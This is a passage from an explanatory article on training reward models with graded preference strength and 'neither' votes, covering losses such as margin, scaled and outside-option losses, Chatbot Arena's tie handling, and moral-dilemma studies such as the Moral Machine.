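Interpreting strength as a share of people also mixes how many raters prefer a response with how much they prefer it. Suppose 100 raters compare the care home response that stresses the son's exhaustion with its improved version, which has one extra sentence. Ninety prefer the improved version, and all 100 describe their preference as slight. A plain reward model learns a gap of 2.20, because nearly everyone agrees. With targets of 0.75 and 0.25, the average target is 0.70 and the gap is only 0.85, because the targets also reflect how little the raters care. Under the guideline of Liu, Pan and colleagues, a rater who expects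 almost everyone to like the extra sentence should call the improved version "better", not "slightly better", even if the improvement is trivial.

### One split vote, four gaps

These methods can give very different results for the same votes. Suppose 75 raters find response A "slightly better" and 25 find response B "much better". The table shows the gap in favour of A that best fits these votes under each loss.

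| Loss | Value for "slightly better" | Value for "much better" | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | none | 1.10 |
| Margin | margin of 1 | margin of 3 | 1.71 |
| Scaled | weight of 1 | weight of 3 | 0 |
| Soft target | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

If most raters slightly prefer response A and a quarter strongly prefer response B, the scaled loss can let the quarter's strong preferences offset the majority's slight ones. The margin loss instead puts A further ahead than if raters had not reported preference strength.

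This happens because the gradient of a single vote under the margin loss can never exceed 1. At a gap of 1.10, each vote for B already has a gradient of 0.75 under the plain loss, and the margin of 3 raises it only to 0.98. The gradient of each vote for A has more room to rise, and a margin of 1 takes it from 0.25 to 0.48. A developer who adopts the Llama 2 loss to give strong objections more weight may therefore reduce their relative weight, at least where a minority holds them.

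### Learning where "slightly" ends

Developers set all the values so far by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that the usual methods are not based on any account of how people choose between graded answers.

Amini and colleagues proved that if each rater perceives the two scores with some random noise, the chance that the perceived difference exceeds *m* is σ(*g* − *m*), where *g* is the actual difference. With the large margins, the margin loss therefore treats "significantly better" as a report that the perceived difference was more than 3, and "better" as a report that it was more than 2. These answers overlap, because a difference of more than 3 is also more than 2. When the scores are equal, the probabilities of the eight possible answers add up to 1.87 instead of 1.

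Afsharrad and colleagues divide the range of possible differences into separate intervals. If the boundaries are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the probabilities for A are

$$P(\text{much better}) = \sigma(g - t_3)$$

$$P(\text{better}) = \sigma(g - t_2) - \sigma(g - t_3)$$

$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(g - t_1) - \sigma(g - t_2)$$

The same formulas with −*g* apply to B, and a difference between −*t*₁ and *t*₁ counts as a tie. With *t*₁ as the only boundary, this is Rao and Kupper's model. If the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A is 2 ahead, then 27% of raters should call A much better, 35% better and 20% slightly better, 11% should see no difference, and 8% should prefer B.

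Only the loss for the top answer has the same form as the Llama 2 loss, with a margin of *t*₃, because here an answer such as "slightly better" also means "not more than slightly". With these boundaries, a "slightly better" vote moves the gap towards 1, whether the gap is above or below it. Under the Llama 2 loss, the same vote means "at least slightly better", so it never lowers the gap.

Training can adjust the boundaries together with the scores, so they don't have to be guessed. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this in 12 comparisons, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Nvidia's two datasets and two benchmarks. They describe their best version as 2–5% ahead of the older methods on average, but in their tables it had the highest score in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. Among the older methods, the scaled loss did best in 5 comparisons, the margin loss in 4 and soft targets in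 3, so this larger test does not confirm the clear lead that the scaled loss had in Nvidia's own test.

Learned boundaries predict the strength of a preference better. On 448 held-out pairs, the new method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The figures were 16.1% and 48.7% for a reward model trained with the margin loss, with boundaries fitted to its scores afterwards.

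They also compared the new method with the plain loss and found fewer ranking errors on RewardBench (282 against 433), which is a real improvement. The average gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but this is harder to interpret. The method includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries, and with them the scores, from growing too large, so the drop may partly reflect smaller gaps overall.

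### When raters mean different things by "much better"

Suppose Anna says "much better" whenever she has a clear preference, and Ben saves it for cases where the other response could hurt someone. They may hold the same opinion of a pair and still give it different grades. Under Nvidia's weights, Anna's vote would then count up to three times as much as Ben's.

This is the most serious objection to training on preference strength, and raters do disagree about grades. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 comparisons, raters' agreement on direction and strength together was only 0.489 out of 1. The differences described earlier between the companies that supply raters also suggest that grades vary with who gives them.

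Nvidia addressed this by averaging and filtering votes as described earlier, which raised agreement to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, because filtering removes disagreements. Averaging also works better if each pair goes to a different mix of raters, so that differences between raters like Anna and Ben balance out.

The averaged grades correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a difference of 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale. Raters who gave both kinds of judgment may have tried to keep them consistent, but a correlation this high would be hard to explain if the grades mostly reflected differences in how raters use words.

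A second answer is to learn what the words mean during training. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by shifting grades by one step, to imitate raters with a different sense of the scale. Even when they shifted every grade, the results on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original data. Unlike a fixed margin, the boundaries this method learns can move to compensate if all raters exaggerate. However, it learns only one set for everybody, and no single set fits both Anna and Ben. Separate boundaries for each rater would solve this, provided the developer records who cast each vote and collects enough votes from each person.

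The 75% definition that Liu, Pan and colleagues propose would give Anna and Ben a common standard, if they can apply it. They would have to estimate what other people think, and a rater with unusual moral views may be poor at that, or may reasonably feel that it isn't what they should be judging. Llama 3's filter depends less on the exact meanings of the labels, since it only matters whether a vote falls above or below one threshold. Anna and Ben may still disagree about where that threshold lies, in which case the filter keeps more of Anna's votes.

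### A wide gap between two bad responses

Better information about preference strength makes the gaps between scores more accurate. For the neighbour request, the votes might show that the civil letter is far ahead of both harassment plans, while the plans are close together. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 would fit those votes, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 would not. But scores of 2, −1 and −2 would fit just as well as the first set because the gaps are the same. A reward model is, in Zhao's words, "not an absolute measurement device". The margin loss, the scaled loss, the soft targets and the learned boundaries all use only the gaps between scores, so they are shift invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss.

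The widest gap between responses doesn't necessarily mark the acceptability threshold, although it does in this example, where it separates the letter from the plans. If a third plan included poisoning the neighbour's dog, most raters would call the vague plan much better than that one, but both would be unacceptable. A graceful letter can also be much better than a clumsy one when both are fine to send. For the same reason, the two clusters of scores that Meta saw under large margins don't divide responses into good and bad. If raters find the vague plan "significantly better" than the detailed one, the margin pushes the vague plan's score up, towards the high cluster, even though the plan is unacceptable.

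Nvidia's ratings offer the best case for treating a strong preference as a sign of absolute quality. Helpfulness ran from 0 to 4, so a difference of 3 or 4 points means that the winner scored at least 3 and the loser at most 1. In that dataset, "much better" nearly always meant that one response was good and the other poor. But without the separate ratings of each response, nobody could tell whether "much better" meant good against poor or poor against dreadful. Helpfulness also differs from moral acceptability, and the detailed plan might score well on helpfulness.

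Liu, Zeng and colleagues happened to test what goes wrong when a developer simply assumes that winners are good. One of their eight losses pushes every chosen response above zero and every rejected response below it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}) - \log\left(1 - \sigma(r_{\text{rejected}})\right)$$

This loss is not shift invariant, so it does produce a zero point. It had the worst average of the eight, at 87.6, and scored only 74.9 on ordinary chat, where the plain loss scored 95.8. In ordinary chat the losing response is often decent and might have won against a weaker rival. On safety pairs, though, this loss scored highest, at 94.0. Those pairs mostly compare a refusal with compliance with a harmful request, so usually one response is acceptable and the other isn't, as the loss assumes. Applied to the two harassment plans, it would give the vague one a positive score.

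Some developers start with absolute judgments of each response but keep only the difference between them, as a preference strength. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response. To train a version with INF-ORM's weights, it gives a pair with one good and one bad response a weight of 10, a pair one step apart a weight of 3, and a pair at the same level a weight of 1. This loss therefore treats a pair of good responses the same as a pair of bad ones, although the original labels were different.

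A model can clearly lead another in head-to-head safety comparisons and still give safe answers less often. In *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere used AI judges to compare its Command A model with others on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 26.4% of its direct comparisons with Command A, yet 80.0% of its answers were safe, compared with 70.4% of Command A's. When both answers were equally safe, the judges picked the better-written one, so Command A could win many comparisons without being the safer model.

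Meta also encouraged Llama 3's raters to improve the winning response after choosing it. A rater could have rewritten the vague plan as a civil letter, and Meta would have ranked the letter first, the vague plan second and the detailed plan third. This ranking would teach the reward model to prefer the letter, but it wouldn't show whether the rater had found the vague plan unacceptable or had improved a plan that was already fine.

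Amini and colleagues suggest that a rater will have a strong preference when one response contains harmful or toxic content. That is plausible if the other response is harmless. If both are harmful, a rater may be appalled by both, see little difference between them, and answer "negligibly better / unsure". The Llama 2 loss treats that vote as an ordinary win for one of the harmful responses, while Llama 3's filter removes the pair from the reward model's training data.

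## How a "neither" vote enters training

Suppose 1,000 raters compare the two plans for harassing the neighbour, with a "neither" option. The vague plan gets 245 votes, the detailed plan gets 90, and 665 raters reject both. The same raters then compare two civil letters. One letter gets 665 votes, the other gets 245, and 90 raters reject both.

Among the raters who picked a winner, the split is 73 to 27 for both the plans and the letters. A reward model trained only on those choices would learn a score gap of 1 in each case. Only the "neither" votes show that raters thought much worse of the plans, so whether the reward model learns this depends on how the developer uses those votes.

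### Deleting the vote

Nvidia records "Neither response is valid" as −100, on a scale where −3 means the first response is much better. The number is only a flag, and the researchers remove it before averaging the votes. Wang and colleagues deleted each such vote from HelpSteer2 but kept the other raters' votes on the same pair. For HelpSteer3, they removed the whole comparison if even one rater had rejected both responses.

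Three to five raters judged each pair, so the stricter rule removes many pairs. If raters voted independently at the rates above, the rule would keep a pair like the two plans 4% of the time with three raters and 0.4% with five. It would keep a pair like the two letters 75% of the time with three raters and 62% with five. The rule therefore removes nearly all the pairs that most raters reject, along with many that most raters accept. The strictest scholar in the Islamic ethics study rejected both responses in 32% of pairs, and would alone have removed 48 of the 150 pairs.

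There is a sensible case for deleting the rejections, because Nvidia wanted reliable preferences and a preference between two responses that both give the wrong time in Singapore is of little use. Deleting them also needn't distort the gap, since 245 votes against 90 still give a gap of 1.

When "neither" pairs are discarded, the reward model rarely trains on two terrible responses side by side. It trains on terrible responses mainly in pairs where they lose to decent ones, so it can learn that they score lower, but not much about which of two terrible responses is worse. If every candidate in best-of-N sampling is terrible, the reward model has to rank responses unlike the pairs it was trained on. Rho and Lee make a similar complaint about HelpSteer2, which used "neither" votes only to clean the data.

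### Counting it as a tie

Chatbot Arena's early ranking code gave each model half a win whether the visitor clicked "tie" or "both are bad". Users noticed this in ehalit's *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, and one asked why the site had two buttons that did the same thing.

Oddly, the treatment can raise a model's rating when it writes an awful answer. In the earlier example of models rated 1100 and 1000, a visitor who votes that both answers are awful moves about 4.5 points from the stronger model to the weaker one.

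A reward model trained this way would have the same problem. Splitting the 665 rejections evenly gives the vague plan 577.5 votes out of 1,000 and shrinks its lead over the detailed plan from 1 to 0.31. The gap between the two letters, which few raters rejected, shrinks only to 0.90. The split treats the rejections as evidence that the two plans are similar, when the raters said only that neither was acceptable.

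How Arena handles these votes today is less clear. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* describes the site's 2024 method as a Bradley-Terry model with ties counted as half a win and half a loss. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which in December 2025 announced the open-source code behind all the site's leaderboards, and Arena's *FAQ* both name the Bradley-Terry model, but neither explains what happens to a vote for "both are bad". A plain Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for rejecting both responses, so the code must convert these votes to another outcome or leave them out.

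Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's 2025 data prepared for measurement research, scores a win as 1, a tie as ½, and both a loss and a "both bad" vote as 0. This at least separates two good answers from two bad ones. If we used these scores in the Elo example, with *K* at 32, a "both bad" vote would lower the stronger model's rating by 20.5 points and the weaker model's by 11.5. The gap between them would shrink by 9 points, as it does when each gets half a win, but both would fall relative to the other models on the site.

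One user in the Hugging Face thread wanted to count "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. Another proposed scoring it as a loss to a "hypothetical perfect AI", which would have its own rating on the leaderboard.

The second proposal nearly works, but the perfect AI would play only when visitors rejected both answers. It would therefore win every game, and the Bradley-Terry model puts no upper limit on the rating of an undefeated player. If the perfect AI also loses whenever a visitor picks one of the answers, its rating settles at a finite level. It then represents an answer that is just good enough, which is more useful than a perfect one.

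Arena has also used rejections without putting them into a ranking. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) reports a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev, who counted how often visitors rejected both answers in comparisons between two of the top 25 models. The share fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 12% after OpenAI's o1, and then to about 9%. If visitors kept getting harder to please after August 2024, as they had before, those figures understate how much the models improved.

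### A phantom option after a rejection

For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues gave rejections their own place in the loss. When a rater picks response *b* from a set, the main part of their loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

With two responses, this is the plain ranking loss. If the rater marks every response as bad, the loss is calculated as if she had picked an extra "phantom" option with a score fixed at 0. Since *e*⁰ is 1, it becomes

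$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{r_i}} = \log\left(1 + \sum_i e^{r_i}\right)$$

Training can reduce the loss from a "neither" vote only by lowering the responses' scores. If the vague plan has a score of 2 and the detailed plan a score of 1, a "neither" vote lowers both, with gradients of 0.67 and 0.24. No vote under the plain ranking loss can lower both scores. A tie can't either, since Sparrow's training treated it as an equal share of the vote for every response in the set.

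However, the loss includes the phantom only after a rejection. When a rater picks the vague plan, the loss compares it only with the other real responses, so her vote doesn't count as evidence that the plan was good enough. Rejections lower the scores, and picking a response never raises them as a group. Even if only one rater in a hundred rejected a set of responses, lowering all their scores together would keep reducing the loss.

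Glaese and colleagues prevented this with a second term, which penalises the scores if their sum moves away from zero:

$$\beta \left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2$$

They describe the phantom's score of 0 as equivalent to the expected average score. It therefore represents a typical response, which may be much better or much worse than the minimum raters would accept.

The position of the scores also depends on *β*, which the developer chooses. In the example that opened this section, 91% of raters accepted one of the two civil letters. If we leave out the off-topic reply that the researchers added to each comparison as a distractor, the raters' votes give the better letter a score of about 0.4 when *β* is 0.1 and about −0.1 when *β* is 0.01.

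Sparrow's designers didn't rely on this zero to block bad responses. To choose among several draft replies, Sparrow compared each reply's preference score with the average score on held-out data, then multiplied the result by a second model's estimates of the probability that the reply followed the rules. Before reinforcement learning, the designers subtracted a running average from the preference scores, which removed any fixed zero.

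### An outside option in every comparison

Rho and Lee count "neither" as a competing option in every comparison, including those where the rater picks a response. They borrowed the idea from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose between options such as bus and car, where staying at home can also be included.

In this model, a rater attaches a value to each response, made up of an underlying score *s* and some random noise. Rejecting everything has a value too, made up of a threshold *c* and its own noise. She takes whichever value is highest. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, each option's chance of being highest is its share of a total, as in the Bradley-Terry model:

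$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by *e*ᶜ, and writing *r* for *s* − *c*, gives

$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{r_i}}, \qquad P(\text{response } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The outside option now has a score of exactly 0, and *r* is the response's score relative to the threshold. Training minimises the negative log probability of the rater's choice.

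If the two plans score −1 and −2, their weights are 0.37 and 0.14, and the outside option's weight is 1. The total is 1.50, so the model predicts that 67% of raters reject both. If the two letters score 2 and 1, their weights are 7.39 and 2.72, the total is 11.1, and the model predicts that 9% reject both. In both cases, the model predicts that 73% of the raters who pick a response pick the higher-scoring one.

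The second pair of scores is the first with 3 added to each. This doesn't change the preference between the responses, but it lowers the rejection rate from 67% to 9%, because the 1 in the formula stays the same while the other weights grow. The model is therefore no longer shift invariant, and the rejection rate determines where zero falls on the score scale.

We can also calculate the scores directly from the votes. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its votes to the "neither" votes, so the vague plan gets log(245/665), or about −1. The losing letter gets log(245/90), or about 1. Its score is positive even though it lost, because more raters chose it than rejected both letters.

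The table compares the four treatments on the same votes.

| Treatment of "neither" votes | Two harassment plans | Two civil letters |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Gap of 1, no zero | Gap of 1, no zero |
| Half a win each | Gap of 0.31, no zero | Gap of 0.90, no zero |
| Phantom option after a rejection | Zero depends on *β* | Zero depends on *β* |
| Outside option in every comparison | Scores of −1 and −2 | Scores of 2 and 1 |

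Sparrow's loss and Rho and Lee's are identical when a rater rejects every response, but differ when she picks one. With an outside option in the comparison, picking a response raises its score by more than it lowers the other's, so picks raise the scores overall and rejections lower them. These effects balance when the predicted rejection rate matches the real one, so no centring term is needed.

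Rho and Lee let the threshold differ between prompts, since people may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. The reward model learns how far each response is above or below the threshold, without estimating the threshold separately. This puts responses to different requests on a common scale, which forced choices can't do. A score of 2 means that raters would choose the response over the outside option by about 7 to 1, whether it is a letter or a recipe.

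The zero is hard to locate if nearly every response is good. If two responses score 5 and 4, only about 5 raters in 1,000 would reject both, so one or two careless clicks would noticeably move the estimate of the zero. Rho and Lee suggest that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough in that case. They recommend improving the assistant first if raters reject almost everything.

### The same idea on real votes

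The team behind Chatbot Arena had used the same formula some months earlier on votes from real people. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict from a prompt how well each of 130 AI models would do on it.

They extended Rao and Kupper's tie model to cover all four of Arena's buttons. If *m* is *e* raised to a model's score and *λ* is a tie setting of at least 1, then

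$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{m_A}{m_A + \lambda m_B + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + m_A + m_B}$$

B's chance of winning has the same form as A's, and the remaining probability goes to ties. The 1 in each formula is the weight of a fictitious "bad" model with a score of 0. When *λ* is 1, ties disappear and the model reduces to Rho and Lee's.

With *λ* at 1.5, two models that score 2 and 1 tie 13% of the time and are both bad 9% of the time. Two that score −1 and −2 tie only 2% of the time and are both bad 67% of the time. So in this formula a tie mostly means two acceptable answers, roughly as the Aya and Islamic ethics studies defined it. Arena visitors had no such definition, so some may have used "tie" for two equally poor answers.

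Frick and colleagues point out that a model's score now reflects its absolute quality as well as its rank. In their best-known result, a router based on their approach, which sent each prompt to a model likely to answer it well, reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. This doesn't test whether scores reflect absolute quality, because good routing only requires knowing which model is better on a prompt, and the result would be the same wherever the zero was.

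### What the film-review experiment measured

In the film-review experiment mentioned earlier, Rho and Lee tested whether a zero helps to block bad responses. To simulate votes, they took the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had the language model they had trained to write positive reviews continue each opening twice. The sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the outside option scored 0. They added Gumbel noise to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest total as the vote. They used 10,000 of these votes for training.

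The simulated raters followed the outside-option model by construction, so the experiment can show whether a reward model recovers the zero when raters vote that way, but not whether people actually vote that way.

The votes also contained a lot of noise relative to the score scale, which ran only from −1 to 1. According to the formula, two continuations with the lowest possible score would be rejected only 58% of the time, and two with the highest possible score would be rejected 16% of the time. Real raters would probably be more consistent in obvious cases.

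The main test compared two ways of using up to 32 responses per prompt. The baseline generated all 32 and chose the one with the highest score. The alternative, which Rho and Lee call an alignment guardrail, generated 16 and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it generated 16 more and accepted the best of all 32 only if that response scored above 0.748. If no response passed, the system could decline to answer.

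Both thresholds are well above zero because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. To set them, the researchers collected scores on hard prompts, where the language model rarely wrote anything acceptable. If *F*(*x*) is the share of those scores that are at or below *x*, the threshold *τ* for *N* responses satisfies

$$F(\tau)^N = F(0)$$

This makes the best of *N* responses to a hard prompt as likely to fail as a single response would be with a threshold of zero.

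| Outcome with a budget of 32 responses | Baseline | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable winners that passed | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable winners that were blocked | 177 | 336 |
| Acceptable winners that passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable winners that were blocked | 74 | 548 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, but the guardrail also blocked about a third of the acceptable winners, up from about 5%. (The counts in each column add up to 2,000, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.) That trade may suit a medical chatbot that can pass a question to a doctor better than an assistant that writes birthday messages.

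The baseline used the same reward model, including the outside option, with a threshold of zero, and more than half of the unacceptable winners still passed. The 70% reduction therefore came from raising the threshold. The higher thresholds still depend on the zero point, because their formula starts from *F*(0).

Rho and Lee also tried stopping as soon as the best response scored above zero. This cut the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, because many prompts needed only the first 16 responses. Stopping early let through 225 unacceptable winners, slightly more than the baseline.

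### Why rebalancing the votes moves the zero

Machine-learning developers often balance their data when one answer is much rarer than the others. Doing this with "neither" votes would distort the measure of how often raters find neither response acceptable.

Suppose a developer thinks that 90 rejections out of 1,000 votes on the civil letters are too few to learn from. She keeps all 90 but only a tenth of the other votes, leaving about 67 for one letter and 24 for the other. Their scores become log(67/90) and log(24/90), or roughly −0.3 and −1.3. The gap is still about 1, but both letters now seem unacceptable, even though the raters' original votes haven't changed.

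Rho and Lee give the general formula, which comes from work by the economists Charles Manski and Steven Lerman in 1977. If response *i* had a share *Q*(*i*) of the original votes and has a share *H*(*i*) after rebalancing, and 0 stands for the outside option, the learned score is

$$r'_i = r_i + \log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}$$

In the example, the shift is log(1/10), or −2.3. Deleting half of the "neither" votes would instead raise every score by log 2, or 0.69. Deleting all of them, as Nvidia did, would raise the scores without limit, so an outside-option model can't be trained on the remaining votes.

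The problem comes from selecting data by how people voted. A developer can collect extra comparisons on harmful requests without shifting the zero point, as long as she keeps every vote on each pair. If some votes are already missing, she can correct the shift by giving the remaining ones more weight, provided she knows what share of each kind of vote was kept.

Filtering by preference strength can cause the same problem. If a developer keeps only strong preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, but keeps every "neither" vote, rejections make up a larger share of the training data and all the scores fall.

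### Two copies of the same plan

The outside-option model has a flaw in that adding identical copies of a response lowers the predicted probability that a rater rejects them all. Suppose the vague plan scores −1. Shown on its own, it is rejected with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. With two copies, the probability of rejecting both is 1/(1 + 2*e*⁻¹), or 58%. With ten copies, it is 21%.

Copying a plan to harass someone doesn't make it more acceptable, so the rejection rate should stay at 73%. It falls in the model because each copy gets its own random noise, and more copies make it more likely that at least one gets noise that raises its score enough to be accepted. But a rater who reads the same text twice should judge it the same way both times.

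Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company paints some of the buses blue, the formula predicts that a third will now drive. Rho and Lee acknowledge the underlying assumption but consider it tolerable for their purposes, and they say that tasks with correlated alternatives would require modeling the noise differently. Frick and colleagues use the same formula for "both bad", so their model has the same flaw.

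Two responses to the same request often make the same points and the same mistakes, though they are rarely exact copies. Suppose raters see two nearly identical responses, 60% of them accept one or the other, and 40% reject both. The outside-option model gives each response a score of −0.29, which counts as unacceptable because it is below zero. A response that 60% of raters would accept on its own should score 0.41, so the duplication has made an acceptable response count as unacceptable.

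The threshold rule from Chen and colleagues avoids this. Only the better response has to reach the rater's threshold, so a second copy changes nothing. To turn the rule into a probability, we can let the threshold vary from rater to rater along a logistic curve centred on 0:

$$P(\text{neither}) = \sigma\left(-\max(r_A, r_B)\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model can then divide the remaining votes between A and B. The two models predict the following rejection rates.

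| Responses shown, with their scores | Outside-option model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| One response at −1 | 73% | 73% |
| Two copies at −1 | 58% | 73% |
| Ten copies at −1 | 21% | 73% |
| Two plans at −1 and −2 | 67% | 73% |
| Two letters at 2 and 1 | 9% | 12% |

The threshold model has the opposite problem when responses differ. If one letter is warm and the other is firm, some raters may accept only the first and others only the second, so offering both should reduce rejections. The threshold model can't represent this reduction because the lower-scoring letter has no effect on the predicted rejection rate.

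Economists have a compromise, the nested logit model, in which the noise on the responses is partly shared:

$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\sum_i e^{r_i/s}\right)^{s}}$$

This model is the same as the outside-option model when *s* is 1, and it becomes the threshold model as *s* approaches 0. When *s* is 0.5, raters reject two copies of the vague plan 66% of the time. A developer could estimate *s* by asking some raters to judge a response alone and others to judge it beside a near-copy.

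Showing raters two copies of the same response would also help reveal what they mean by "neither". Zhou and colleagues' theory of abstention includes a rule that nobody abstains between two copies of the same thing. Raters who use the button only for responses they can't compare would have no reason to press it when the two plans are identical, while raters who use it to reject bad responses would press it as often as they would reject the plan on its own.

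The threshold can move whichever formula a developer picks. Chen and colleagues found that rejections of unchanged pairs rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. If both models in a pair were equally good, the outside-option model would score each at 1.0 on the first year's votes and 0.5 on the second year's. A reward model trained on both years together would learn a zero point between the two standards. A developer who had recorded the date of each vote and kept some unchanged pairs in the comparisons would see those pairs' scores fall by 0.5, and could add 0.5 to all the scores from the second year.

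## What people answer in moral dilemmas when they need not pick a side

A "neither" option is useful for training only if people have moral judgments that a forced choice would hide. Psychologists have tested whether they do by giving two groups the same dilemma and offering only one group a third answer.

### Whom should the car spare?

The Moral Machine is probably the largest forced-choice study in ethics. Visitors to its website decided whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable accident. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, give an example in which the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors made 39.61 million such decisions by clicking the outcome they preferred.

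The accidents differed in nine factors, and the researchers estimated how much each one affected the choices. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They had weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over large people, and people of high social status over people of low status.

Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore these things. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) therefore asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about eight of the nine factors, one at a time. They randomly split them into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

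In the first group, which had to choose whom to save, 87.7% chose women. When the second group could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Random assignment should make the groups' views similar, so presumably at least 85.6% of people would save women if they had to choose but ignore gender if they could. A reward model trained on the forced votes would learn a score gap of about 2 in favour of saving women, although nearly everyone thinks the car shouldn't consider gender.

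The two answers are consistent, because a person can believe that a car should never take gender into account and still prefer to save the woman if forced to choose. The forced vote records that preference but not the person's objection to choosing by gender.

"Treat equally" is also more than a tie. As a judgment about lives, it means that neither is worth more than the other. But people who choose it as an answer about how to program cars reject both of the other policies, much as they would by choosing "neither."

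The result may mean that people held an egalitarian view all along and the Moral Machine obscured it, or that the third answer let them avoid an unpleasant decision.

The pattern across questions favours the first reading. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was whether to save more people or fewer. If people had only wanted to avoid deciding who dies, they could have chosen equal treatment there too.

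### An answer without the word "kill"

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive whatever people thought of equality. They suggested that the third answer could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

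Bigman and Gray had already tested a less comfortable wording of the third answer with 843 Americans. It said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it on gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). On lawfulness, however, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law with this wording.

Awad and colleagues calculated that support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower under this wording on half of the questions. Differences between the participants may explain some of that drop, since the first study used samples chosen to resemble the two countries' populations and the second used an American online panel. Still, changes this large show that the share of people choosing a third answer depends a good deal on how that answer is worded.

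Awad and colleagues also had their own data from the Moral Machine, where visitors who had judged 13 accidents could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. A visitor who wanted the car to ignore age could put the age slider in the middle. The page didn't label the midpoint, so visitors couldn't have chosen it for its attractive wording.

Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status. In the accidents, though, the same users had favoured people of high status. Awad and colleagues took this difference as a sign of an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on. For age, most users still leaned towards saving the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment.

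The sliders may understate support for equality. Each one started near the preference the website had estimated from the user's forced choices, and people often leave a setting where they find it. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-adjusted slider. The pattern was similar among users who moved a given slider, though the starting position could have influenced them too.

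Both methods show that most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. The results differ for age. People using the sliders can probably overlook equal treatment too easily, and Bigman and Gray's first wording makes it too easy to choose.

### What happens when the third answer has consequences

If a car can avoid a woman in its path only by hitting a man, one of them will die, and "treat equally" doesn't specify which. A person could choose this third answer without noticing that, as we would expect if they wanted to avoid the problem.

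Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, removed that possibility. Their third answer was a rule for deciding who dies regardless of personal features. Depending on the version, the car would choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or stay on course. Participants judged all three versions for choices between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman.

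People still mainly preferred impartiality, so its appeal does not depend on leaving the outcome vague. But they found doing nothing the most attractive rule, ahead of random choice. If they cared only about fairness between the two people, random choice should have done better, because it gives both the same chance of surviving, while doing nothing lets the woman die because she happens to be in the way.

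A preference for inaction could be a moral principle or a wish to stay out of the decision, and some people may not separate the two. Aktas, Yilmaz and Bahçekapili (2017), in *Moral pluralism on the trolley tracks*, asked Turkish students about a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Of the 153 who thought diverting it was wrong, 42 chose the justification that it is wrong to interfere with the natural course of events. The researchers wrote this option to cover both acceptance of fate and avoidance of responsibility.

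### Who is in the wrong?

In everyday conflicts, people can find fault with both sides or neither. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five labels: the poster is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information.

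Except for the last label, each reply contains two absolute judgments, one about the author and one about the other person. For example, a user who answers "author" is also saying that the other person did nothing wrong. The table arranges the replies this way for the 2,500 stories in the dataset's development set.

| | Other person not in the wrong | Other person in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Author in the wrong | 29.8% | 4.8% |
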